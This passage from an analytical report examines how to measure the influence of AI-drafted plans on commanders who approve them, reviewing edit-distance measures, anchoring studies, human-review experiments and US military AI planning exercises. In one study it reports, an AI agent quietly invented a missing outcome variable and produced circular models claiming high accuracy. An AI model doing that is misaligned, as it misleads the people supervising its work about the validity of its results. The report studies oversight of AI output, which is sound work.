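Edit distance instead counts the changes made to the draft. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Correcting the brigade's fuel from 200,000 gallons to 150,000 takes two edits, the same as fixing two typos. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of changing a temperature from 273 K to 298 K, which is a tiny edit but a factual correction. Swapping two long annexes takes thousands of edits and may change nothing that matters.

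Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, proposed a measure meant to handle moved text. It uses a compression algorithm, which describes a text as a series of chunks, each as long as possible, that have already appeared. The distance is the number of extra chunks the algorithm needs when the edited text follows the original, so a moved paragraph adds very little. They tested it on 800 timed edits by four accounting experts. When they included the reference text that the experts could paste from, its correlation with editing time was 0.81, against 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. Without that text, the correlations were close (0.71 and 0.68). Both distances measure effort rather than importance, and the most important change in an order may be a two-character correction to the fuel figure.

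### When the commander answers first

None of these measures shows whether the commander changed her mind. For that, she has to record her own answer before she opens the draft. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two usual formulas for choices between options:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the software ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions she switched to match the software ÷ decisions where she first disagreed with it

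In an order with 20 decisions, a commander's own answers might match the draft on 12 and differ on 8. If she switches to the draft's answer on 5 of those 8 after reading it, her final agreement fraction is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, and her switch fraction is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 per cent.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two measures that help show whether those five switches were wise. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched when she was wrong and the software was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer when she was right and the software was wrong. Suppose the draft was right in four of the eight disagreements and she was right in the other four. If she switched in three of the first four and two of the other four, her relative AI reliance is 75 per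 cent and her relative self-reliance is 50 per cent.

These measures leave out every case where the commander and the draft made the same mistake, such as both using yesterday's fuel figure. They also need a correct answer, which many decisions in an order don't have. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed them mostly for classification tasks and that text from generative AI may need different ones.

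For quantities, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

If a commander first estimates that the operation needs 500 tonnes of fuel, the draft proposes 800, and she settles on 680, the weight she gave the draft is 180 ÷ 300, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the draft, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

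*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, describes several weaknesses of this formula. If her own estimate was already 800, the formula divides by zero, so the measure excludes officers who agreed with the draft from the start. The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A final figure of 850 gives 1.17, and 450 gives −0.17 because she moved away from the advice. Researchers often reset such values to 1 or 0, which can disguise the size of the effect. Another version divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This keeps the result between 0 and 1, but gives 0.125 for the final figure of 450, as if she had moved slightly towards the draft.

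An average weight can also hide differences between officers. Ten officers with an average of 0.6 may each have moved 60 per cent of the way, or six may have copied the draft while four ignored it. A weight of 0.6 is not in itself a mistake, since a weight of 0.5 is sensible when advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate. Moving from 500 to 680 tonnes cut her error from 200 tonnes to 20 if the operation needed 700, but added 180 unnecessary tonnes if it needed 500.

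Writing down an answer first also makes the commander think about the question before she sees the draft, which commanders may not do in ordinary use. A weight measured this way may therefore understate how much the draft influences a commander who reads it first.

### Two groups and two drafts

The anchoring index avoids that problem by comparing groups. Researchers randomly assign officers to see either a low or a high figure, so nobody has to commit to an estimate beforehand.

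Anchoring index = (typical final figure with the high draft − typical final figure with the low draft) ÷ (high draft − low draft)

Suppose the two drafts propose 400 and 800 tonnes, and the officers' mean final figures are 480 and 720. The index is the gap between the final figures divided by the gap between the drafts, 240 ÷ 400, or 0.6. An index of 0 means the drafts made no difference, and 1 means the final figures differed as much as the drafts did. The original index uses medians, as *Fooling with facts* (2019) points out, so that a few extreme estimates don't distort it.

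The two groups alone don't show which draft had more influence. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a calibration group that saw no anchor and set their low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. Suppose officers without a draft choose 500 tonnes on average. The low draft then moved the average by 20 tonnes out of a possible 100, and the high draft moved it by 220 out of a possible 300. The index is still 0.6, but nearly all of the influence came from the high draft.

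The index describes groups, so it can't identify which officers the draft influenced. It also works only for quantities, but the same design can be used for a choice between courses of action. If 80 per cent of commanders choose course A when the draft recommends it, and 30 per cent choose it when the draft recommends course B, the recommendation changed the share choosing A by 50 percentage points. Measuring this effect doesn't require knowing which course was better.

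### The plan made without the draft

Survival share does not include such a comparison. If 85 per cent of a draft's commitments appear in the signed order, that does not mean the software determined 85 per cent of the plan. A competent staff with the same map, mission and units would have made many of the same choices, such as using the only available bridge.

Measuring the draft's real contribution requires a second, comparable staff to plan the same mission without seeing the draft. If that staff's plan contains 60 per cent of the draft's commitments, the draft accounts for 85 − 60, or 25 percentage points. It could have influenced the 40 per cent of commitments that the independent staff did not choose, and it led to the adoption of 25 of those 40 points.

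This baseline matters because a plan made without the draft can still match much of it. Yuan and colleagues made a flight, hotel or attraction in an accepted itinerary unavailable and had planning programs revise the trip. Programs that edited the existing itinerary kept about 92 per cent of it. A program that planned the trip again without using the old itinerary still matched about 65 per cent of it, because the traveller's requirements and most of the available options were the same.

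The baseline can also be much lower. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites experiments by Fox and colleagues in which as little as 15 to 20 per cent of a plan survived when a program planned afresh. If the independent staff had matched only 20 per cent of the draft, the same survival share of 85 per cent would mean that the draft accounted for 65 percentage points. A headquarters therefore can't use a baseline from another kind of mission or from travel planning.

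One independent staff isn't enough either, because staffs differ. If three teams match 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the draft, its estimated contribution ranges from 15 to 35 points. That estimate is also a net effect, since some officers may drop a good idea because software proposed it. The 25 points of influence could also be improvements, so someone who doesn't know where each plan came from would still have to judge which was better.

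This comparison requires a headquarters to do the staff work that the software was meant to save, so it is practical for a sample of exercise missions but probably not for every order.

### The records a headquarters would need

Most of these measures require the software's original, unedited draft. If the staff overwrites that file and keeps only the signed order, nobody can calculate a survival share later. A useful version history would also record who made each change and when, to separate the captain's corrections from the commander's, and include any orders that later amended the plan.

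Weight of advice and the switch fraction require the commander's own answers from before she saw the draft. The Army's process already produces some of these in her planning guidance and the criteria she approves. If a headquarters dated the guidance and criteria and kept them with the draft, it could compare them with the draft without adding a step. The error-catch rate requires a list of errors in the draft, which in practice means planting some during exercises. An anchoring index requires two versions of the same draft, which no headquarters should issue for a real operation.

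Review time is easy to log but harder to interpret. Devatine and Abraham timed their accountants from when they received a text to when they submitted the edited version, so the times include any interruptions. Very short times are more informative. For example, a commander who approves a 16,000-word order four minutes after opening it can't have read it all, because she would have had to read 4,000 words a minute. An hour between opening and approval is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because the file may just have been open on her screen. Ma and colleagues collected fuller evidence, including prompts, revisions, time per step, screen recordings and people's spoken reasoning, which is realistic with 20 volunteers but hard to imagine in a working command post.

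Nobody could calculate any of these measures from what the American programmes have published, which is mainly announcements and user counts.

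## What happens when people review machine-made plans in experiments?

Existing experiments provide several of these measures. In those most like approving an order, people received a plan from a computer and then accepted, changed or rejected it. The plans covered flights, errands, robot movements and data analyses, which are very different from a brigade attack, but participants faced the commander's basic problem of deciding what to do with a finished proposal.

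### A route the pilot didn't ask for

The most useful of these experiments is Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). It gave 30 pilots from eight major airlines a flight-planning program and four flights to plan. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. For each flight, they looked at the weather along the route and decided what the aircraft should do.

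The program came in three versions, and the researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each. In the simplest version, the pilot clicked on navigation points to sketch a route, and the program filled in the fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes. Pilots with the second version could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third version did all this and, as soon as the case opened, also proposed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. These pilots could keep the original route, take the computer's or work out another. All thirty pilots had the same weather data and could have arrived at the same plan.

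The pilots thought aloud, and their remarks on the first case show how each started planning. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook. A pilot who could only sketch routes drew one detour to the north and another to the south, leaving more room on the southern one because he thought the storm might move further south than forecast. A pilot who could request a route looked at the radar and decided to go north before he asked the computer, and its answer matched what he had in mind. A pilot with the fullest version already had a northern route on his screen and began by comparing the estimates for it.

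All that did no harm in the first case, where north was a sensible way to go. Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the program would recommend a poor route, because it treated the weather forecast as fact and ignored the chance that it was wrong. Experienced pilots know that forecasts are uncertain, and the researchers wanted to see whether a route already on the screen would stop them from using that knowledge.

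One of the designs seems to have led some of the 30 pilots to accept a poor change of route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, found that four times as many accepted it with that design as with another. This ratio is less firm than it sounds because only ten pilots used each design, so the counts were either four against one or eight against two. If the designs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as four against one about 30 per cent of the time, and a gap as large as eight against two about 2 per cent of the time.

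The experiment is still better designed than most later work because ten of the pilots planned without a computer-made route, and their choices show what pilots do without a draft.

A draft order based on yesterday's fuel figure fails in the same way as the computer's route. The arithmetic is right, but the program treats an uncertain number as certain.

### Flaws on the page and flaws behind it

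How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on where the errors are. The clearest evidence comes from two review tasks that Ma and colleagues gave to 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers from one large technology company. The participants first edited a plan that contained five planted flaws and described how to analyse a company's employees' use of an AI assistant. They then criticised the finished analysis, which contained the same five flaws and three more.

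| Planted flaw | People who caught it in the plan | People who caught it in the finished analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped the employees who never used the assistant | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Measured use in only one way | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Turned an arbitrary threshold into a conclusion | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Used a bar chart of correlations as the main exhibit | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
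| Scaled a chart so that tiny differences looked large | not in the plan | 3 of 20 |
| Described steps that the code did not carry out | not in the plan | 0 of 20 |
| Never stated that the result was close to zero | not in the plan | 0 of 20 |

The first five rows add up to 39 catches in the plan out of a possible 100, an error-catch rate of 39 per cent. The rate for the same five flaws in the finished analysis was 28 per cent. People may be less critical of finished work than of a plan, but everyone saw the plan first, and some may not have bothered to repeat a complaint. The second task also asked them to write instructions for the next version rather than edit the text.

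The bottom two rows are more informative because the two flaws take different work to notice. A reader can notice that a plan drops the non-users by thinking about the question it is meant to answer, since an adoption rate can't be calculated without them. To notice that the write-up never reports its own result, she has to find the correlations, see that they are about −0.005, which means no relationship, and compare them with the paragraph underneath, and none of the 20 did. A drafted order contains both kinds of flaw. A commander can see from the order alone that it keeps no reserve, but she can only find an outdated fuel figure by comparing it with the logistics officer's latest report.

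The participants had already missed a similar error in work they had supervised themselves. In the first part of the session, they had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and this was stated in the written instructions. The agent usually invented the missing information from other columns, such as long working hours, and then predicted it from those same columns. The resulting accuracy of 90 per cent or more is meaningless, because the model only recovers a rule that the agent made up. Fifteen people finished with a working model. Eleven of the models were circular in this way, and none of the people who built them noticed.

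These people had steered the work from the beginning, so supervising a draft as it takes shape does not guarantee that people will catch its errors. However, the task normally gets several days, and the researchers chose it because the agent reliably makes this mistake. The result of 11 out of 15 therefore shows how people handle a well-hidden error, but it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

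In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people recruited online judged eight plans for a robot with two grippers that had to move balls between rooms. Each plan listed the robot's moves in plain language, so a patient reader could check every step. For example, a robot in room 3 can't leave from room 1. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Two plans came from a conventional search program, and both were correct. The other six came from three versions of a planner based on a language model, GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong.

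People judged 88 per cent of the search program's plans correctly, and 76 per cent of the plans from the basic version of the language model. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The search program made no mistakes, so 88 per cent is how often people accepted a good plan. If they accepted the language model's good plans equally often, they must also have accepted about 36 per cent of its bad ones. That share may be somewhat lower, because people trusted the language model less from the start and may have rejected more of its good plans.

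Another version of the planner came with an explanation, and people's accuracy rose to 88 per cent. The researchers wrote each explanation by hand, stating whether the plan was correct and, if not, which step failed. People read this before deciding, so they had already been told the answer, yet they still got about one plan in eight wrong. The paper presents the higher accuracy as a benefit of explanations, but no headquarters could supply explanations like these for a real order, because nobody there would know in advance which orders were flawed.

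### Edits that make a good plan worse

Finding a flaw helps only if the reviewer then improves the plan, and the largest of these studies suggests that people often don't. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks, such as changing money, setting an alarm and booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, had written a numbered plan for each task, and a software agent carried out the plan in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed.

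About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to accept them unchanged. Some people in each half could correct the agent's actions or choose different ones while it was working. The researchers graded every plan from 1 (low quality) to 5 (complete and correct). The last column of the table shows the average grade for each of the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Grade of the original plan | Average grade after editing |
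|---|---|---|
| Change money | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book a flight | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Only the plan for changing money got better. The other three were already sound, so they could not improve, and all three got worse. In the alarm task, the final result was worse too. In one group, the alarms were right 95 per cent of the time when nobody edited the plan and 75 per cent when people could edit it. In the other group, the figures were 89 and 82 per cent.

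Participants' edits suggest how this happened. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything nested beneath it, which is where the plans listed details such as times and account numbers. Some participants found the plans too detailed, and others wished for an undo button. Some seem to have been tidying the plans and deleted details that the agent needed. An officer who shortens a long annex to make it readable could do the same.

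The flaw in the money plan was small and easy to fix. The plan put two currency exchanges into one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants could split a step in two by pressing a button. Nobody got both exchanges without editing, and only 10 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other did with it, so the error usually survived review. The plan would have looked sensible to anyone thinking about money rather than the software. A commander who knows tactics well but the drafting program's conventions poorly would be in the same position.

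The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so these figures may slightly flatter the editors.

Stepping in while the agent worked gave more consistent results. The plan for the Japanese trip was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who had left the plan alone, 6 per cent of those who could only watch ended up with the right trip, compared with 23 per cent of those who could correct the agent. The mistake was easier to catch once an actual itinerary was on the screen, but most people still let it pass. Military staffs also find mistakes during execution, but by then the battalions are moving and a correction is much more disruptive.

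People may also overrate a plan because they helped change it. In one version of the robot task, Chen and colleagues let participants choose the line from which the language model should rewrite its plan. The rewritten plan was no more certain to be correct, and people judged such plans correctly 69 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for plans they couldn't send back. Yet their trust was higher, at 4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that people assumed a revised plan must be better.

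Neither difference was statistically significant, and the comparison of trust was not quite fair, because people had just learned whether the ordinary plans were right or wrong but got no such feedback on the revised ones. The suspicion is still worth taking seriously for a headquarters, where a commander can now send a draft back with one comment and get a new version in seconds. She may read the second version less closely because it contains her own correction.

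### Trust, confidence and experience

He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the money plan, which never worked, 89 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other trusted it. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

For the other two flawed plans, the share of people who trusted them ranged from 79 to 97 per cent, but those figures overstate how often that trust was misplaced. The researchers counted every plan below the top grade as one people should have distrusted. The credit card plan had a grade of 3, yet without human help it still led to the right payment 78 per cent of the time, so most people who trusted it got what they wanted.

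Confidence was also an unreliable sign of quality. In this study, people who could neither edit the plan nor step in were the most confident. Those who could edit were less sure of the plan and found the work more demanding, and their plans were slightly worse on average. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. A commander who feels sure of a drafted order may simply trust the software.

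People also misjudge how closely they supervise AI. Before the session, Ma and colleagues asked participants how much human involvement AI needs in their usual work, on a five-level scale, and then rated what each of them actually did. Of the 12 with less experience of data analysis, seven claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. Part of the gap may exist because they were describing their ordinary jobs and this task was unfamiliar. Still, a headquarters shouldn't rely on asking its officers how carefully they check AI drafts.

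Some mildly encouraging evidence suggests that experience helps, though not that it solves the problem. When Ma and colleagues questioned people about the models they had built, the eight most experienced averaged 51 per cent and the others 22 per cent. The only two participants who spotted or avoided the circular reasoning were data scientists.

But three of the eight experienced people scored zero. One of them gave the whole job to three AI agents and ran out of time before reading their output. Four of the six experienced people who finished a model had built a circular one. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' performance and their flying hours, type of flying or computer use. In the study by He and colleagues, people who had used language models more did not end up with better plans.

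Expertise most likely helps only the people who spend time using it, which leaves them less time to finish the task. Ma and colleagues split their participants by how well they understood their own work. Those who understood it best finished about 30 per cent of what the task required, and the rest finished about 76 per cent. Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any questions about how it had been done. A staff with a deadline at 0200 faces the same choice between understanding an order and finishing it, and the finished order is the one that reaches the commander on time.

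### Who in a headquarters these people resemble

The studies differ in ways that affect how much each can show about a drafted order.

| Study | Reviewers | Flawed machine plans | Could people change the plan? | Any group without a machine plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | 1 of 4 cases | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, plan-editing task | 20 professionals | The only plan | Yes | No |
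| Chen and colleagues | 30 people online | 3 of 8 | In one version of the planner | No |
| He and colleagues | 248 people online | 3 of 6 | About half of them | No |

The last column matters most. The study by He and colleagues compared people who could edit a plan with people who couldn't. This measures how much review changes a draft, but not how much the draft changed the outcome, because nobody wrote a plan from scratch. People planning their own currency exchange might also forget the second transaction. Of these studies, only the one with the pilots has the comparison needed to detect anchoring, and it has ten people in each group.

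In the three newer studies, people dealt with one machine plan at a time. The pilots could compare the computer's route with the original one, but nobody reviewed a ranked comparison like the one a staff gives its commander. A reviewer with a single plan asks whether it is good enough, but a reviewer with three ranked plans may ask only which is best and never consider that all three share a mistake, such as an outdated fuel figure.

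Participants in these experiments also had more reason to be suspicious than most commanders would. Half the plans He and colleagues used were flawed, and Ma and colleagues asked participants outright whether the plan was good. The catch rates are therefore probably higher than a headquarters would achieve on equally difficult errors.

In some ways a commander is better placed to review a plan than the online participants were. They earned five pence for each good plan, while she has soldiers' lives to think of. She also knows her trade far better than most of them knew the agent they were using, and she can ask a logistics officer about the fuel.

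The pilots are the best match for a commander, since they judged plans in their own profession and are used to being responsible for the result. But they worked alone, and none of the plans they judged was longer than a route. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who work on flight plans at the airline and are closer to a planning staff.

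Most of the other participants resemble the captain who first opens the AI draft more than the commander who signs it some hours later. The commander reads a draft that other people have already corrected, and a second reader ought to help. The figures from Ma and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. Twelve of their 20 participants (60 per cent) noticed that the plan dropped the non-users. If the captain and the commander each independently had a 60 per cent chance of catching that flaw, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. Four of the 20 noticed the arbitrary threshold, so on the same assumptions both readers would miss it 64 per cent of the time.

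A second reader of the same kind would help very little with the two flaws that nobody caught, although with only 20 people the true catch rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. A second reader therefore helps most with errors the first would probably have found anyway. The commander's review is also unlikely to be independent of her staff's, since she knows they have been through the draft. No one in these experiments had to approve a plan that somebody else had already checked.

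## What has happened when military staffs plan with AI?

In staff exercises, several people work on each plan. Over the past two years, American war colleges and training centres have let some officers plan with language models. Most accounts come from instructors and officers who took part. They usually describe what people did with a draft without counting how often, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how common it is.

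### A plan the resources couldn't support

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a game about the Pacific held at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were on a course for the staffs of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army forces across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset. In an earlier experiment with officers from the Army's northern command, they had found language models unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about geography.

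The team asked Donovan for solutions in an early phase, as soon as the rules allowed. It adopted Donovan's first recommendation, which looked sound but did not account for the available resources. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised that resource limits made the plan unworkable. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the team delayed necessary changes by holding on to the plan and nearly lost the game as a result.

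Wilcox and Metcalf read this as anchoring and automation bias, and both seem to be present. The team built on the first plan it saw, as anchoring predicts, and one officer trusted the software despite a flaw the team had already found. But the rest of the team did find the flaw, and staffs working without AI can also take half an hour to discover that they have planned with trucks they don't have. The article gives no result for a team that planned without Donovan, so the game can't show whether officers starting with a blank map would have noticed sooner. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and use it to support a wider argument against handing staff work to AI agents.

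In Wilcox and Metcalf's other example, from 1 July, new Army strategists had to propose American policy after a hypothetical Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so the draft did not determine the outcome, though it may still have made the proposal more aggressive than it would otherwise have been. Neither the students nor the software brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf think the software missed it because it can't reason its way to something absent from its training data and instructions. GPT-4o's training data certainly covered Taiwan, so a simpler explanation is that nothing in the scenario prompted the subject. The facilitator also remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out since it dropped out of the news. The software probably didn't cause the students' omission, but it didn't catch it either, and a staff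 that relied on it to do so would have been overconfident.

### Marines who asked each other instead

Officers can also ignore the tool. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and on usage rates visible to the vendor, but it includes no figures from either.

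Students used the model mostly during mission analysis and less as planning went on. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers, but they chose to persist, so they may have been more skilled users to begin with. Many others started out enthusiastic but grew frustrated when they couldn't get useful results from their prompts. When students had a question, they tended to ask the people around the table.

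Expertise also affected how much students wanted to use the model. In the earlier, smaller exercises, many students filled posts outside their own field, and an Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much more eager to use the model when he had to plan logistics or information operations. In the large final exercise, more students worked in their own specialty. They felt little need for the model and often found its answers redundant when they consulted it.

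This is reassuring about experts but less so about everyone else. Officers relied on the model in the areas they knew least about, where they were also least able to spot a wrong answer and where anchoring research suggests a draft would influence them most. An artillery officer who asks for a logistics plan, for example, gets something he could not have written and can't easily check.

Unlike a commander with a drafted order on her desk, the Marine students could also choose not to use the tool. Chapa and Cantu see the low use as a problem and recommend building the model into the process, with checkpoints at mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment. How much the model would then influence officers depends on the order of work. If officers finish their own analysis before comparing it with the model's, which is one of their suggestions, the headquarters keeps a record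 of what its people thought first. If the checkpoint starts with the model's output, it begins the way the War College game did.

### Tidy plans at U.S. Forces Japan

Students have little to lose by ignoring a tool or trusting it. Denzel, a Marine planner at the headquarters of U.S. Forces Japan, describes the use of AI models in real campaign planning in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026). The planners work mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside Maven Smart System. They also tried Ask Sage, which gives access to several companies' models.

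He warns about plans with no visible error. The models produced balanced frameworks that looked complete and included every objective, and he has seen staffs treat such frameworks as an acceptable substitute for a decision. A commander who approves one may endorse every line of effort without settling which should get less when ships or money run short. An experiment that plants errors in a document and counts who catches them could not test for this flaw, because a plan can omit that choice even if every sentence in it is correct.

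The same tools helped his own team find such a choice. The headquarters prepares forces, manages an alliance and carries out policy, often at the same time. Each framework the models drafted organised the work neatly around one of these roles and neglected another. Because drafting a new framework took almost no effort, the planners made several, looked for where each failed, and told the commander that no single one was enough. The commander accepted three separate roles, each with its own missions.

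Denzel's planners used several drafts to find the hard question, whereas the War College team had one draft and built on it. The comparison is loose because Denzel's planners had more time, knew their headquarters well and were designing a campaign rather than an attack for the next morning. His account is also one planner's view of his own office, and he gives too little detail to count the times staffs accepted a framework too easily. He suggests that staffs show the commander AI-generated frameworks with an analysis of where each one fails, in a form that others can audit later. Those records would also be useful evidence if staffs kept them.

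### Could deference be the right choice?

If the software plans better than the staff does, a commander who approves its drafts unchanged may be making the best use of it, even though we have so far treated going along with it as a danger. The strongest evidence for that view comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of Air Force trials in Las Vegas. Companies build planning software in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through simulated problems with and without it.

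DASH-2, a 2025 Air Force experiment, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target already identified. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and the Air Force believes a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

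A general on the programme told reporters that the software made 10 plans in roughly eight seconds, while people made three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather, and he expected to need people to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

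People probably could not check all 6,000 solutions to the 20 problems. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes for the 300 solutions to a single problem and nearly 17 hours for the whole set. In practice, software would have to filter the solutions first, so the officer would review a short list and never see the rest.

DASH-3 followed in the autumn of 2025 and required whole courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard. According to War on the Rocks, viable means roughly that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. The plan that misled the War College team would not have been viable by that definition.

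If those two figures held in a real headquarters, reviewing the software's plans could easily do more harm than good. Reviewers who repair flawed drafts will also spoil some sound ones. The table shows how many they can spoil, if they repair half of the flawed drafts they see, before the headquarters would do better to sign everything unread.

| Flawed drafts in 1,000 | Repaired by review | Sound drafts | Review helps only if it spoils fewer than |
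|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the best DASH-3 tool) | 15 | 970 | 15, or 1.5% |
| 300 (the 70 per cent case in DASH-2) | 150 | 700 | 150, or 21% |
| 520 (people in DASH-3) | 260 | 480 | 260, or 54% |

Review is worth having only if officers spoil at most 14 of the 970 sound drafts, and that limit of 1.5 per cent is very strict. In the laboratory study of everyday tasks, when online volunteers edited a sound plan for setting alarms, the share of correct results fell by 20 percentage points in one group and 7 in the other. Officers reviewing plans in their own field should do better than that. However, the table treats every flaw as equally serious. If one missed flaw sends a battalion over a bridge that can't carry it, and a needless edit only wastes ten minutes, review is worth having at much higher rates of spoiling.

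The 97 per cent figure also needs several qualifications, most of which Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, gave in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The figure is for one company's tool out of several, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. That company had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Somebody in a headquarters would have to repeat that preparation as the situation changed, and it would not catch an out-of-date fuel figure.

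The people were at a disadvantage because the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The problems included electronic warfare and a drifting Navy ship, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They were given about 20 pages of documents beforehand, the same as the software, but some forgot or misremembered the contents in the rush. They also used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Forty-eight per cent is therefore a fair estimate for stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but probably a poor one for an experienced staff planning the sort of operation it has rehearsed.

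The general's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved weather. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so human operators added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 per cent figure may be a poor guide to how often the software would make subtle errors about weather.

Creating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A viable plan may still be the wrong one. If ten options are all possible with the available fuel and forces, someone has to decide whether to risk the tanker aircraft or give up surprise.

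The larger gap is that the trial compared software working alone with people working alone. Whether a commander should defer to the software depends on what happens when an officer reviews its draft. If 97 per cent of the drafts were viable, review helped if 99 per cent of the approved plans were viable and did harm if only 90 per cent were. The published accounts do not give the percentage of approved plans that were viable. They do describe a lieutenant who was sceptical at first but came to trust the software, partly because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. Her trust may have been well placed, but it grew in a trial where someone had prepared the data, and she could not have seen that on her screen.

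An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College has the same limitation. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students who did mission analysis by hand with two who used AI agents. The larger group took about five hours (70 person-hours) and the pair took two (four person-hours). The instructor and student who wrote it up rated the pair's briefing 60 per cent equivalent to the group's, or 90 per cent without the slides that needed maps and diagrams. The rating measured how closely the briefing matched the group's, so it would fall even where the software did better. The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments, because the agents' instructions had not covered them properly. A commander who read only that briefing would have had to notice the omission herself.

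### What officers corrected at Fort Polk and Fort Leavenworth

A few accounts do describe review. The one closest to a commander's situation is *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point by three staff captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. At the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade used AI tools to produce three complete operation orders, each in about 23 hours.

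Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer described the defence aloud at the map for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A tool transcribed them, and half an hour later an AI program had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander had already developed the courses of action at the map, deliberately without AI, so the draft could hardly have anchored the choice between them.

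The software could still introduce errors. The captains found wrong unit designations, phase lines in reverse order, and names of control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate units on a map) that did not exist in the original order. Some travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains report that section chiefs caught these errors because their training and discipline kept them from treating the software's output as already checked. The captains could list only the mistakes that somebody found, and they did not count those or the edits, so the share of errors caught cannot be calculated.

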